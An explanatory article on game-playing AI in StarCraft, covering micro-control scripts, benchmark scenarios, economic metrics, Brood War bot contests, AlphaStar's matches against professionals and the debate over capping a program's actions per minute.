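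### When control changes what to build

In the examples so far, better control made an army somewhat more effective. Control that is fast and precise enough can also reverse which unit beats which.

Siege tanks are Terran units that fire long-range shells which damage everything in an area. Blizzard's *Game Guide* describes their damage as massive and their weakness as poor sight, since they can fire further than they can see. Zerglings are small Zerg units that take few resources to produce and attack only at close range. They tend to arrive in large groups, so a single tank shell can hit many of them.

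In 2011 two players wrote a script in StarCraft II's map editor to control Zerglings attacking siege tanks. In their forum thread, *Automaton 2000 micro bot*, they reported that 100 Zerglings destroyed all 20 spread-out tanks and 19 Zerglings survived. The Zerglings cost 2,500 minerals, and the tanks cost 3,000 minerals and 2,500 gas.

When a tank began to aim, the script predicted which Zergling it would hit, normally the closest, and moved the others away before the shell landed. A shell that could have killed several Zerglings killed only one. The pair also tried making the tanks prioritise Zerglings with more neighbours, and the script adjusted to that too. In another demonstration, 20 Marines beat 40 Banelings, Zerg units that explode on contact, without losing a Marine.

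The Zerglings needed about 8,000 actions per minute, or more than 130 a second, and a scene in which Marines retreated while shooting needed 15,000. The script's creators said they "failed horribly" when they tried the same control by hand. The fights were staged, with no other Terran soldiers to protect the tanks, and the script relied on exact information about how the tanks choose targets. The results don't show that Zerglings would beat a normal Terran army.

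Running Zerglings at a line of siege tanks usually wastes minerals when a person does it, but it could be a good plan for a program with this control. AlphaStar's control of Stalkers against the professional player MaNa raised the same issue in a full game, and that issue is one reason researchers cap a program's actions.

### Testing one skill at a time

Researchers can test one skill at a time by removing most of the rest of the game. *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2015) proposed a set of Brood War scenarios for this. The benchmark's website, StarCraft AI, lists four scenarios on controlling units, one on navigating around obstacles and two on strategy.

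In the first control scenario, the bot has a faster unit with a ranged weapon against a stronger, slower enemy. The bot would lose a direct fight but can win without taking damage by kiting. In the second, it has to accept some damage. In the third, it can't win and has to survive a chase for as long as possible, as a scouting worker often does. The fourth gives both sides identical armies, so the result depends on positioning and choice of targets.

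Most of these use a score based on the square root of each surviving unit's health, divided by how long the fight took. The square root makes two soldiers at half health worth more than one at full health, which fits the Marine example. The strategy scenarios test whether the bot can stop a Zealot rush, probably by building a wall, and how quickly it replaces a building that the enemy destroys.

The published results cover only four bots and have many gaps, and the bots' ranking changes from one scenario to another. Nova was the only bot with a positive score in the first kiting scenario, and Skynet had the best score in the second. UAlbertaBot had won the 2013 AIIDE competition, but it got the lowest possible score in the rush scenario, losing all 25 of its units without killing any of the four attackers. In full games, its simple plan was to rush with Zealots itself, so it could win many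 games without being good at stopping a rush.

SMAC's small battles also isolate control, though with one agent per soldier. For the economy, Kim and colleagues have a mini-game in which the player must meet production and income targets within a time limit. Another of their mini-games gives the player a fixed army and several buildings to defend, with no production at all. At the middle difficulty level, the language model Grok 4.6 won 83 percent of the production games and 13 percent of the defence games, while Gemini 3.7 Flash won 67 and 60 percent. In full one-against-one games at the middle level, Grok won none and Gemini won 43 percent. The production game alone would have put them in the wrong order. (The game engine handles aiming and other details, so the defence game is mostly about where to send groups of units, not about micro in the strict sense.)

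Testing micro and macro separately doesn't show how they compete for a player's time. A person could do well on both tests and still play poorly when they have to do both at once. Liquipedia's *Micro and Macro* gives the example of a player who forgets to train workers while raiding the enemy's workers. A program that can give orders everywhere at once doesn't have to divide its time this way.

### Which skill won?

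A full game tests both the economy and the control of units, but its result doesn't show which mattered. Under Lanchester's square law, a player with 20 percent more soldiers has the same advantage as one whose soldiers each have 44 percent more firepower. A win by either player counts the same in the win rate, so researchers need measurements taken during the game to tell the two advantages apart.

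For macro, the most widely used measure among players is the Spending Quotient, from a 2011 forum post called *Do you macro like a pro*. Its author collected data by hand from 2,084 StarCraft II ladder games. Grandmaster players made an average of 3.7 workers a minute over the first 28 minutes, and Bronze players 1.5. Better players also left fewer resources unspent at any given income. But unspent resources rose steeply with income, roughly doubling for each extra 500 resources per minute among Grandmasters, so a fair measure has to allow for that. The formula is

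SQ = 35 × (0.00137 × *I* − ln *U*) + 240

where *I* is average income per minute and *U* is average unspent resources. A player with an income of 1,000 and 500 unspent scores 70. With 1,000 unspent, the score falls to 46.

In 2020, Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser trained a model to predict a player's league from a recorded game (*Improving StarCraft II Player League Prediction with Macro-Level Features*). It was exactly right 62 percent of the time and within one league 94.5 percent of the time. Actions per minute (APM) was the most useful input, followed by the Spending Quotient. They treat APM as a measure of micro, which is questionable because APM counts commands to train workers as well as commands to soldiers.

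The Spending Quotient varies a lot between games, and it drops even when a player has a good reason to save. It may also be a less useful measure of a bot's skill than of a person's. People leave minerals unspent largely because they are busy, while a bot can spend every mineral on time and still buy the wrong things.

Measures in studies of language-model players need more care, because the same name can mean different things. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), the "resource utilization ratio" is average spending per time step and reflects economic development. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), the ratio covers only the time until the player first reaches maximum supply, and a high value may indicate poor play. Ahn and colleagues also treat a high value as a possible sign of poor play, but attribute their own system's high value to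 its use of expensive units. *DSGBench* (2025) uses the share of collected resources that the player spends. This is clearer but needs to be read alongside income, because a player who collects 1,000 minerals and spends 950 scores higher than one who collects 5,000 and spends 4,500.

Time spent at the supply limit has a similar problem. A player who is stuck at 40 supply because of a missing building has made a mistake. But Ahn and colleagues measure time at the game's maximum of 200, and they note that this time can increase simply because battles continue after a player has built a full army.

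The obvious measure of fighting is the loss ratio, the value of enemy units destroyed divided by the value of a player's own losses, but it reflects the economy as well as micro. In the earlier battle of 10 soldiers against 8, both sides had equally good soldiers and control, yet the larger army destroyed 8 and lost 4, a ratio of 2 to 1, because its economy had given it more soldiers.

The loss ratio needs to be read alongside the value of each army over time. StarCraft II replays record the data for this, including the mineral and gas value of each player's active forces, as *macro econ parser* explains. If the winner's army was worth far more before the first big fight, the winner probably won through macro or by taking fewer early losses. If the armies were equal in value before the fight and one was far ahead afterwards, control, position or a better mix of units made the difference.

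In *Global State Evaluation in StarCraft*, Erickson and Buro (2014) estimated how an ordinary player would have done with each player's army. They replayed battles from 391 recorded Protoss games in a simulator, with a simple script controlling both sides from the same starting positions. Players get credit for control if they did better than the script in the same battle, so a win due only to a larger army doesn't count.

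This measure predicted the winner poorly. After 15 minutes, it was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Income and unspent resources together gave 64 percent, the number of each type of unit gave 66, and the area covered by a player's units gave 71. This is weak evidence that micro hardly matters. The simulator didn't support many of the units in late battles, so Erickson and Buro had to ignore those battles. Much of the benefit of good control earlier in the game would also already show up in the number of surviving units.

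When Kim and colleagues removed their program's memory of earlier events, its win rate fell from 43 to 20 percent, over 30 full games in each condition. Its share of the resources gathered by the two sides barely changed, from 39 to 37 percent, and its share of army strength fell from 44 to 40 percent. Its share of the enemies destroyed fell much further, from 49 to 34 percent, so the program seems to have won less often mainly because it used its army less well.

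## How have programs fared against human players?

Before December 2018, no program had beaten a professional StarCraft player in a full game, and according to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten even a high-level casual player. Within a year, AlphaStar had won ten games against two professionals and reached the top league on Battle.net. The conditions changed from match to match, so the scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know the conditions.

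### Brood War bots against each other

The longest record comes from Brood War, where bots have mostly played other bots. The first AIIDE contest, in 2010, drew 26 entrants across four events. The main event used the full game with fog of war. In its final, Overmind, a Zerg bot from the University of California, Berkeley, beat Krasi0, a Terran bot.

Churchill, in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, describes how Overmind won. It defended its base until it had Mutalisks, which are fast flying units, and then used them to pick off whatever the opponent had left unguarded. Overmind's team did not enter the next year because they had found that early rushes by any of the three races beat it easily, and they did not want to publish its code, as the rules now required.

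From 2011, software ran the games, and each bot played every other bot many times. The top three bots in that year's AIIDE contest formed a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can fit. Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur, and Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet.

In 2012 the organisers let bots save files between rounds, so that a bot could learn which of its openings worked against each opponent. UAlbertaBot chose among three openings with a rule called UCB1, which picks the opening *i* with the largest value of

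*wᵢ* + √(2 ln *N* / *nᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the opening's win rate so far against that opponent, *nᵢ* is the number of games in which the bot has used it, and *N* is the total number of games. The second term is large for openings the bot has rarely tried, so the bot keeps testing them. UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60 to 68.6 percent over the contest. But two of the three openings were poorly implemented, and Churchill, who led the bot's development, writes that it would have finished second instead of third if it had rushed with Zealots in every game.

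The 2017 contest was decided by which bots learned from their earlier games. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues report in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that 28 bots played 41,580 games in two weeks. A bot called Iron led for most of that time, but it did not learn, and its win rate slowly dropped. Two bots that did learn, ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, passed it around round 85 of 110. ZZZKBot finished first with a win rate of 83.1 percent, ahead of PurpleWave with 82.5 and Iron with 81.5.

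These are the winners of the two conference contests:

| Year | AIIDE | CIG |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Overmind | No winner (technical problems) |
| 2011 | Skynet | Skynet |
| 2012 | Skynet | Skynet |
| 2013 | UAlbertaBot | Skynet |
| 2014 | IceBot | IceBot |
| 2015 | tscmoo | ZZZKBot |
| 2016 | Iron | tscmoo |
| 2017 | ZZZKBot | ZZZKBot |

A third contest, the Student StarCraft AI Tournament, began in 2011 as coursework for 50 students in Bratislava and had 78 entrants by the winter of 2017–18. CherryPi, from Facebook's AI researchers, won the open division that winter. It lost 3–0 to a bot called KillerBot early on but beat it 4–2 in the final, using what it had recorded in the earlier games.

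The bots improved over these years. Organisers kept some old bots in the contests as a benchmark, and these did worse each year. Expert players who watched the games thought newer bots played more like people, with proper plans for the middle and late game. But ZZZKBot, which won both conference contests in 2017, opened every game with one of four simple rushes from a single base. That was enough to beat other bots, most of which picked a plan at the start and followed it to the end.

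Human players could exploit this rigidity. In one game that Čertický and colleagues describe, a player noticed that the bot's units chased his Zergling whenever it came close. He ran the Zergling past the bot's army, which followed it around the whole map while he built up his own forces. The bot may have correctly calculated at each moment that its army could beat one Zergling.

AIIDE also staged games between an expert player and the top bots in 2010, 2012 and 2015, but Churchill's history doesn't give the scores.

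### Stork at Sejong University

The best-documented match between Brood War bots and a professional took place at Sejong University in Seoul on 31 October 2017. Lee (2017) reports in *AI still has long way to go* that Song Byung-gu, a former world champion who plays as Stork, faced four bots: ZZZKBot from Australia, tscmoo from Norway, CherryPi, and MJ Bot, which a team at Sejong had built to play against people.

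Song beat all four bots in a total of 27 minutes. The longest game, against MJ Bot, took about ten and a half minutes, and the shortest took four and a half. The organisers' account differs slightly from the newspapers'. Čertický and colleagues, who include the head of the MJ Bot team, list only three bots, leaving out CherryPi, which would make the score 3–0.

Two weaker players also each played one game against each of the three bots on the organisers' list. A novice with a ladder rating of about 1100 lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and beat MJ Bot only because a programming bug kept the bot from finishing the game. A mid-level player rated about 1500 lost all three games. So the bots won five of six games against the amateurs and none against the professional. With one game per pairing, these results are only a rough measure, but they place the bots somewhere in the wide gap between a decent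 amateur and a professional.

The bots lost despite their speed. The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports 19,000 actions per minute for the Norwegian bot, compared with up to 600 for top players. Tyson (2017), in *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*, noted that the bots were not limited to human dexterity. Song told Lee that the bots played in stereotyped ways and made poor decisions in combat, although he was impressed by how MJ Bot prepared for his attacks. MJ Bot had already lost most of its practice games against 20 human players.

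Song also guessed that people might start losing within three or four years if companies such as Google and Facebook put more work into StarCraft. It took less than 14 months, though in StarCraft II rather than Brood War. In Brood War, handwritten rules still did well. MIT Technology Review reported that in a later contest, a hand-coded bot finished ahead of entries that used more machine learning, from Facebook and a Chinese group. Churchill, who helped organise the contest, said that bots could beat some amateurs but were not even close to the experts.

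### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recorded games, then improved by playing in a league of programs designed to keep it from cycling through the same strategies. In the final version, each main agent spent about 35 percent of its games playing itself and 50 percent playing past members of the league, with more games against those that beat it most often. The other 15 percent were against opponents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters, which were programs trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. Another group, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. Throughout, a penalty discouraged the main agents from drifting too far from human play. The imitation stage used 971,000 games by players in the top 22 percent. The league stage trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's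 specialised AI chips, and stored almost 900 versions as opponents. The version that played in December 2018 came from an earlier league that ran for 14 days, in which each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years.

### Ten wins in December 2018

AlphaStar beat its first professional opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. TLO specialises in Zerg, but this version of AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss too. Synced (2019) reported that he prepared with about a hundred games and described his Protoss as decent but below professional level.

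DeepMind trained its agents for another week and then invited Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. On 19 December, AlphaStar beat him 5–0 as well. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

All ten games used the same map, Catalyst, and the same version of StarCraft II. AlphaStar had a limit on its actions and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It played through the raw interface, so it received data on every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. Fog of war still hid everything outside its units' sight.

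AlphaStar's five straight wins against MaNa are unlikely to have been luck, since an equally strong player would win five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But MaNa played a different agent in each game. DeepMind drew the agents from a mixture of league members that was hard to exploit as a group. They favoured different units and plans, so what MaNa learned about one agent's habits was of limited use against the next.

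Some of AlphaStar's choices surprised the professionals. For example, it put more workers on a base than people normally do, which costs minerals early but leaves spare workers to move to the next base or to replace losses. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he had not thought of. MaNa said the games had made him realise how much he relied on forcing human opponents into mistakes.

AlphaStar's control of its units, especially Stalkers, drew the most attention. These soldiers can learn to Blink, or teleport a short distance, so a quick enough player can pull each one out of a fight just before it dies. In one game, MaNa had built a large group of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar attacked them with Stalkers from several sides, managed the separate groups at the same time, and won. A person would have had to jump between the groups on the screen, neglecting the others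 while controlling one.

The fight that probably decided the second game was similar but involved different units. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes how AlphaStar kept its army bunched as it moved into MaNa's base, killed the most vulnerable defenders first and used a special ability to lift other defenders off the ground. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, AlphaStar sent some units to attack his workers. It also gave orders at its own base during the same few seconds.

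Many viewers concluded that AlphaStar had won because it controlled its units in ways no person could match. DeepMind instead credited better decisions about the economy and in combat. Which explanation is right depends largely on how fast and precise AlphaStar was during fights, and averages over whole games don't show that.

### MaNa wins the eleventh game

After the December matches, DeepMind trained a new version of AlphaStar that had to use the game's camera. It saw units in detail only in the part of the map on its screen, could act only there, and had to decide when to look elsewhere. It trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. DeepMind estimated its rating at more than 7,000 MMR, almost as high as an equivalent agent using the raw interface.

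MaNa played this version live during the January broadcast and won. AlphaStar relied on a large army of Stalkers. MaNa loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and threatened AlphaStar's base from behind. When the Stalkers went back to defend, he withdrew, and when they moved out again, he returned. AlphaStar kept sending back much more of its army than it needed, and MaNa meanwhile built enough Immortals to win a direct fight. The trick was much like the one with the Zergling in Brood War and worked for the same reason, since each retreat was sensible on its own but repeating it lost AlphaStar the game.

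Korzekwa suggests three possible reasons for the loss: the new agent handled the camera badly, it needed more training, or AlphaStar had always had exploitable weaknesses and MaNa had now played enough games to find one. He thinks the first two mattered most, partly because this agent seemed less able to manage events on opposite sides of the map. One game is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Nor is it enough to conclude that the camera version was weaker overall, since a player who wins 80 percent of games still loses one in five on average.

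AlphaStar won ten games against human players and lost one, as reports such as Fortune's (2019) noted. The version that lost had a different view of the game from the versions that won.

### Ninety games on Battle.net

In July 2019, Blizzard and DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play on Battle.net's European server against players who had opted in, as most did. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents didn't know when they were facing it. This version used the in-game camera, had a stricter limit on its actions, and could play as and against all three races. The matchmaking system chose its opponents, and the games took place on four of the seven maps then in use.

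DeepMind tested it at three stages of training. The version that had only imitated people reached an average of 3,699 MMR, above 84 percent of ranked players. A version from 27 days into league training reached the top 0.5 percent. The final version then played 30 games with each race:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
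| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range, and DeepMind placed AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server. The win rates look modest by comparison because the matchmaking system paired AlphaStar with opponents who were also near the top of the ladder.

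Opponents' strength also explains why Terran and Zerg have different ratings despite the same number of wins. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the ratings with a formula from Blizzard, in which a player rated *r* beats an opponent rated *rᵢ* with probability of about

Φ((*r* − *rᵢ*) / 568)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A win rate of 60 percent corresponds to a lead of about 144 points. If all the opponents in a set had had the same rating, AlphaStar's Terran would have been facing players rated about 5,900, and its Zerg players rated about 5,700. (Under the Elo formula, a lead of 144 points would give a win rate of about 70 percent, so an MMR gap is worth less than an Elo gap of the same size.)

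Thirty games leave a lot of uncertainty. For a measured win rate *p* in *n* games, a common 95 percent confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 18 wins in 30 games, *p* is 0.6 and the interval runs from 42 to 75 percent. So these games alone can't establish that AlphaStar's Terran or Zerg was better than the opponents it met. For the 25 wins with Protoss, the interval is 66 to 93 percent, which is clearly above half.

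The Terran interval converts to about 5,800 to 6,300 MMR, or roughly between 50th and 250th place on the European ladder at the time. This uncertainty makes little difference to the claim that AlphaStar was better than almost everyone who plays StarCraft II, but it matters much more for a comparison with professionals, who are concentrated at the top of the ladder. The results for single match-ups are even less certain. AlphaStar's Zerg had an estimated rating of 6,500 against Zerg, based on six games, and 5,531 against Terran, based on ten.

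To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the 200 most recent ladder games of TLO, who by then was helping DeepMind and became a co-author of the paper. They got 6,334, almost exactly what Battle.net reported. AlphaStar's best race was therefore rated slightly below a professional whom an earlier AlphaStar had beaten 5–0. The earlier match was easier for AlphaStar, however, because TLO had played Protoss instead of his usual Zerg, and AlphaStar had needed to learn only one match-up on one map, with a full view and a looser limit on its actions.

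DeepMind's January estimates placed the agent that beat MaNa at close to 7,000 MMR, but they were based mostly on games between programs. The later AlphaStar was rated on games against people, under tighter conditions, so comparing the two sets of ratings does not measure progress between January and October.

In DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that the new restrictions made for compelling games, but that as a professional he could still spot some weaknesses.

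### Serral at BlizzCon

On 1 and 2 November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California, could play against AlphaStar. It again had a camera and a limit on its actions, according to *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019).

Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player who had won the 2018 world championship, was one of the people who played AlphaStar, and a much stronger opponent than TLO or MaNa. According to informal accounts from people who followed the games, AlphaStar won four and lost one. Serral's win came against its Terran, which had failed to wall off its bases. They also described AlphaStar as very polished in the early and middle game, but still weak at scouting, placing buildings and playing long games.

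AlphaStar won four of five games against Serral, which is its most impressive result on paper but also one of the least certain. If two players were equally strong, a given one would win at least four of five games 19 percent of the time. This was also an informal show match at a convention, with no prize and no chance to prepare for this opponent. The result suggests that AlphaStar could compete with the very best players in a short series, but not that it would have beaten them in a tournament.

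### Programs after AlphaStar

DeepMind did not follow these games with a longer match against a world champion. Other groups then tried to reach a similar level with less computing power. Wang and colleagues reported in *SCC* (2020) that their program, StarCraft Commander, used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation and beat Grandmaster players in test matches, then top professionals at a live event.

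Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star in 20 games against each of three professionals. This was harder in one respect than AlphaStar's five-game matches, because a professional who plays the same program 20 times can look for a weakness and keep using it. ROA-Star still won at least half of its games against each professional. But by the Wilson formula, a score of 10 out of 20 is consistent with any true win rate from 30 to 70 percent.

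Tencent, the Chinese technology company, built a program that beat StarCraft II's hardest built-in opponents, but people could still beat it, as Chiu reported in *StarCraft II’s best bots crushed by Tencent’s AI algorithms*.

The closest parallel outside StarCraft is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Two teams of five fight in real time under fog of war, but each player controls a single hero and nobody builds a base or an army, so the game tests teamwork and combat more than macro. In 2017, an earlier OpenAI bot beat top players in one-against-one games. OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games to professional teams in August 2018, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. Soon afterwards, it won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against members of the public.

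OpenAI Five played under looser conditions than AlphaStar did on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it played with simplified rules and only some of the game's heroes, had hand-coded parts for certain tasks, and did not have to use a camera. But OpenAI tested it in far more games, and its public record shows that a small share of opponents found ways to win. AlphaStar's 90 games could not have measured such a small share nearly as well.

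Nobody appears to have staged a match between a program and a professional StarCraft player in 2025 or 2026. The language-model programs of those years have mostly played against the game's built-in AI. Researchers have recently claimed superhuman play in Generals.io, but that game is far simpler. The evidence on how StarCraft programs fare against strong human players still comes mainly from AlphaStar's games in 2018 and 2019, with some later evidence from SCC and ROA-Star.

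### The conditions side by side

The table covers the Sejong and AlphaStar matches. In the results, the program's wins come first.

| Date | Program and opponent | Result | What the program saw | Limit on its speed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2017 | Brood War bots v. Stork | 0–4 (0–3 in the organisers' account) | All visible units, as data | None | One game per bot |
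| 31 October 2017 | Brood War bots v. two amateurs | 5–1 | All visible units, as data | None | One loss due to a bug |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar v. TLO | 5–0 | All visible units, as data | Action cap | Protoss only, one map; TLO not playing his usual race |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar v. MaNa | 5–0 | All visible units, as data | Action cap | Protoss only, one map; a new agent each game |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar v. MaNa | 0–1 | Camera view | Action cap | Protoss only, one map; agent trained for seven days |
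| 2019 | Final AlphaStar v. Battle.net players | 61–29 | Camera view | Stricter action cap | All races, four maps; anonymous accounts |
| November 2019 | AlphaStar v. Serral | 4–1 (informal accounts) | Camera view | Stricter action cap | Show match at a convention |

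## How should a program's speed be limited?

The Brood War bots that lost to Stork had no limit on their speed. AlphaStar played all its matches under an action cap, which limits how many actions a program may issue in a given period. DeepMind tightened that cap between the December 2018 matches and the Battle.net games. Setting a cap at a human level is hard because actions per minute (APM) counts easy and difficult actions alike and leaves some actions out.

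### What APM counts and misses

Korzekwa tested the measure by playing two games against the built-in AI, one normally and one with as many needless clicks and key presses as he could manage outside combat. His APM rose from 50 to 130, but he judged that he had played about equally well. Professionals also make needless clicks and key presses, especially in the first minutes, when there is little to do. In the second game of the December match, MaNa's speed peaked at 615 APM over five seconds while he switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, possibly just to warm up his fingers.

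EPM leaves out actions that have no effect, but it probably still counts the repeats from a held key. A Zerg player can hold down one key to turn a row of larvae into soldiers, and every repeat produces another soldier. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral issued about 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM, with about a third of them from a held key. On a computer with the right settings, a key can repeat more than 100 times a second, so holding one key can produce over 6,000 APM.

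The game also leaves camera moves out of APM, although people make them constantly. A program that sees the whole map doesn't need them, so it can use all its actions to give orders. When DeepMind included camera moves, the number of actions per game rose from about 1,000 to about 2,000 or 3,000.

APM also doesn't measure precision. Clicking on empty ground and clicking on one injured Stalker in a moving crowd each count as one action, but the second takes a person longer, and they might click the wrong Stalker. AlphaStar identifies the unit directly in its command, so it never misclicks. It can therefore do things in a fight that a person with the same APM can't.

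### How fast people play

The SkillCraft project at Simon Fraser University measured the speed of players at all levels. In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) collected one recorded game from each of 3,305 amateurs, from the Bronze to the Masters league, and added 55 games by tournament professionals. The average speed was 117 actions per minute (APM), with a standard deviation of 52.

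They also divided each game into cycles. A cycle starts when the player moves the view to a new place, includes at least one action there, and ends when the view moves on. Bronze players took about five seconds per cycle and made a little more than four actions in each. Professionals took about half as long, but the number of actions per cycle changed little with skill. That is about 50 actions a minute for Bronze players and roughly twice as many for professionals, leaving out the key presses that select groups of units. Much of a professional's speed therefore comes from moving to the next place sooner.

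Response latency, the time from arriving at a new place to the first action there, averaged 720 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 217. It was one of the two best predictors of skill in four of the five comparisons between nearby skill levels. In the fifth, between Diamond players and professionals, it ranked fourth, and actions per minute (APM) predicted skill better in every run of the analysis.

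Speed also depends on age. In *Over the Hill at 24*, Thompson, Blair and Henrey (2014) analysed the same amateurs, aged 16 to 44, and found that response latency starts to lengthen at about 24 (confidence interval 20 to 29). They found no sign that skill protects against this. A 39-year-old Bronze player takes about 150 milliseconds longer to respond than an otherwise equal 24-year-old, which adds up to 30 seconds over the 200 cycles of a typical 15-minute Bronze game. Older players may partly compensate by choosing simpler units. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* reports that latency also differs by in-game race, because the three races require different routines.

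A "human-level" cap depends on which humans the program is playing. A cap at the SkillCraft average of 117 APM, or about 10 actions every five seconds, would severely handicap a program against a professional. The cap for a match against professionals should be based on action rates in professional games.

### Why an average does not prevent bursts

Suppose that a program may average 180 actions per minute (APM) over a ten-minute game, or 1,800 actions in total. If it averages 150 APM for the first nine and a half minutes, it has 375 actions left. It can use them all in a 30-second battle at 750 APM, and its average for the game will still look low beside a professional's.

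A cap over a shorter window limits this kind of saving. If a program may issue at most *N* actions in any *W* seconds, its sustained speed can't exceed 60*N*/*W* actions per minute. But it can still issue all *N* actions at the start of the window, as fast as the game accepts them. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, and AlphaStar can act at most once per step, so the fastest possible burst takes about 0.045*N* seconds.

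The limit also has to apply to a sliding window, so that it covers every five-second stretch of the game. If it applies only to fixed five-second blocks, a program can use all the actions allowed in one block at its end and all those allowed in the next at its start, doubling the number it can take in a single burst.

For the December 2018 matches, DeepMind limited its program's actions over four time windows at once and discarded any action that exceeded a limit. It based the limits on statistics on human play and consulted TLO and Blizzard.

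| Window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

Under these caps, AlphaStar could in principle issue 50 actions in 2.25 seconds, a rate of more than 1,300 actions per minute, and do it again a few seconds later. The caps on longer periods limited how often it could repeat the burst, but a few seconds can decide a StarCraft battle.

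The caps also applied to AlphaStar's own actions, and the game can count one of those as several. Many viewers were therefore confused when the game's APM counter went above 1,000 in some fights, even though AlphaStar stayed within its limits.

### The dispute over the December matches

When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, it published a graph of actions per minute (APM), which averaged 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface."

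Players objected that averages were irrelevant because AlphaStar had won its battles in bursts of precise commands. TLO's average was especially misleading. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining that his actions per minute were high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and key settings that add and remove units from groups. DeepMind also acknowledged there that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

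DeepMind's other evidence was the high internal rating of its camera-restricted agent. That rating is relevant to the raw interface but is weak evidence about click rate, because the experiment changed what the agents could see, not how fast they could act.

In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five-second period was also slower, at 495 APM to 615. But Korzekwa looked at what the players were doing in those periods and found that MaNa was switching between groups early in the game, while AlphaStar was fighting the battle that probably won the game.

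Korzekwa examined 15 tournament games between professionals, chosen to include players known for speed. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, with some much higher. When he looked closely at the higher peaks, he found that they included repeated clicks or orders to train units, and he couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215 APM.

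In every game against MaNa, AlphaStar's speed in combat peaked at just under 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher. It averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds 14 times, and more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds six times. Korzekwa concluded that this speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it.

His measurements have weaknesses. He decided by eye which periods counted as combat, and he isn't an expert player. The software he used to read the recordings also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the periods are only five seconds long. Still, the gap between AlphaStar's roughly 500 APM of precise orders and a typical human peak of 200 to 350 is too wide for small timing errors to explain. The precision of AlphaStar's clicks, which these errors don't affect, made its advantage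 larger than the APM figures suggest.

Speed alone wasn't enough to win, since Stork had beaten bots that were much faster than he was. AlphaStar had to build a sensible economy and get a good army to the right place before fast control could win the battle. The December games can't show whether the same decisions would have beaten MaNa at human speed, because AlphaStar didn't play him at that speed.

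How strictly a program's speed should be capped depends on what the match is for. A test of who wins at StarCraft doesn't need to limit speed, but a test of judgement has to hold it roughly equal. A former semi-professional player, commenting on Korzekwa's article, called the whole debate over APM misguided. In his view, skill at StarCraft consists of working out very quickly which actions to take, so a program that does this faster is better at the game. He is partly right, since thinking faster also helps professionals beat amateurs, and nobody calls that unfair. But people are also limited by their hands. If someone had told MaNa exactly which 40 orders to give over the next five seconds, he couldn't have given them all.

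### The cap of 2019

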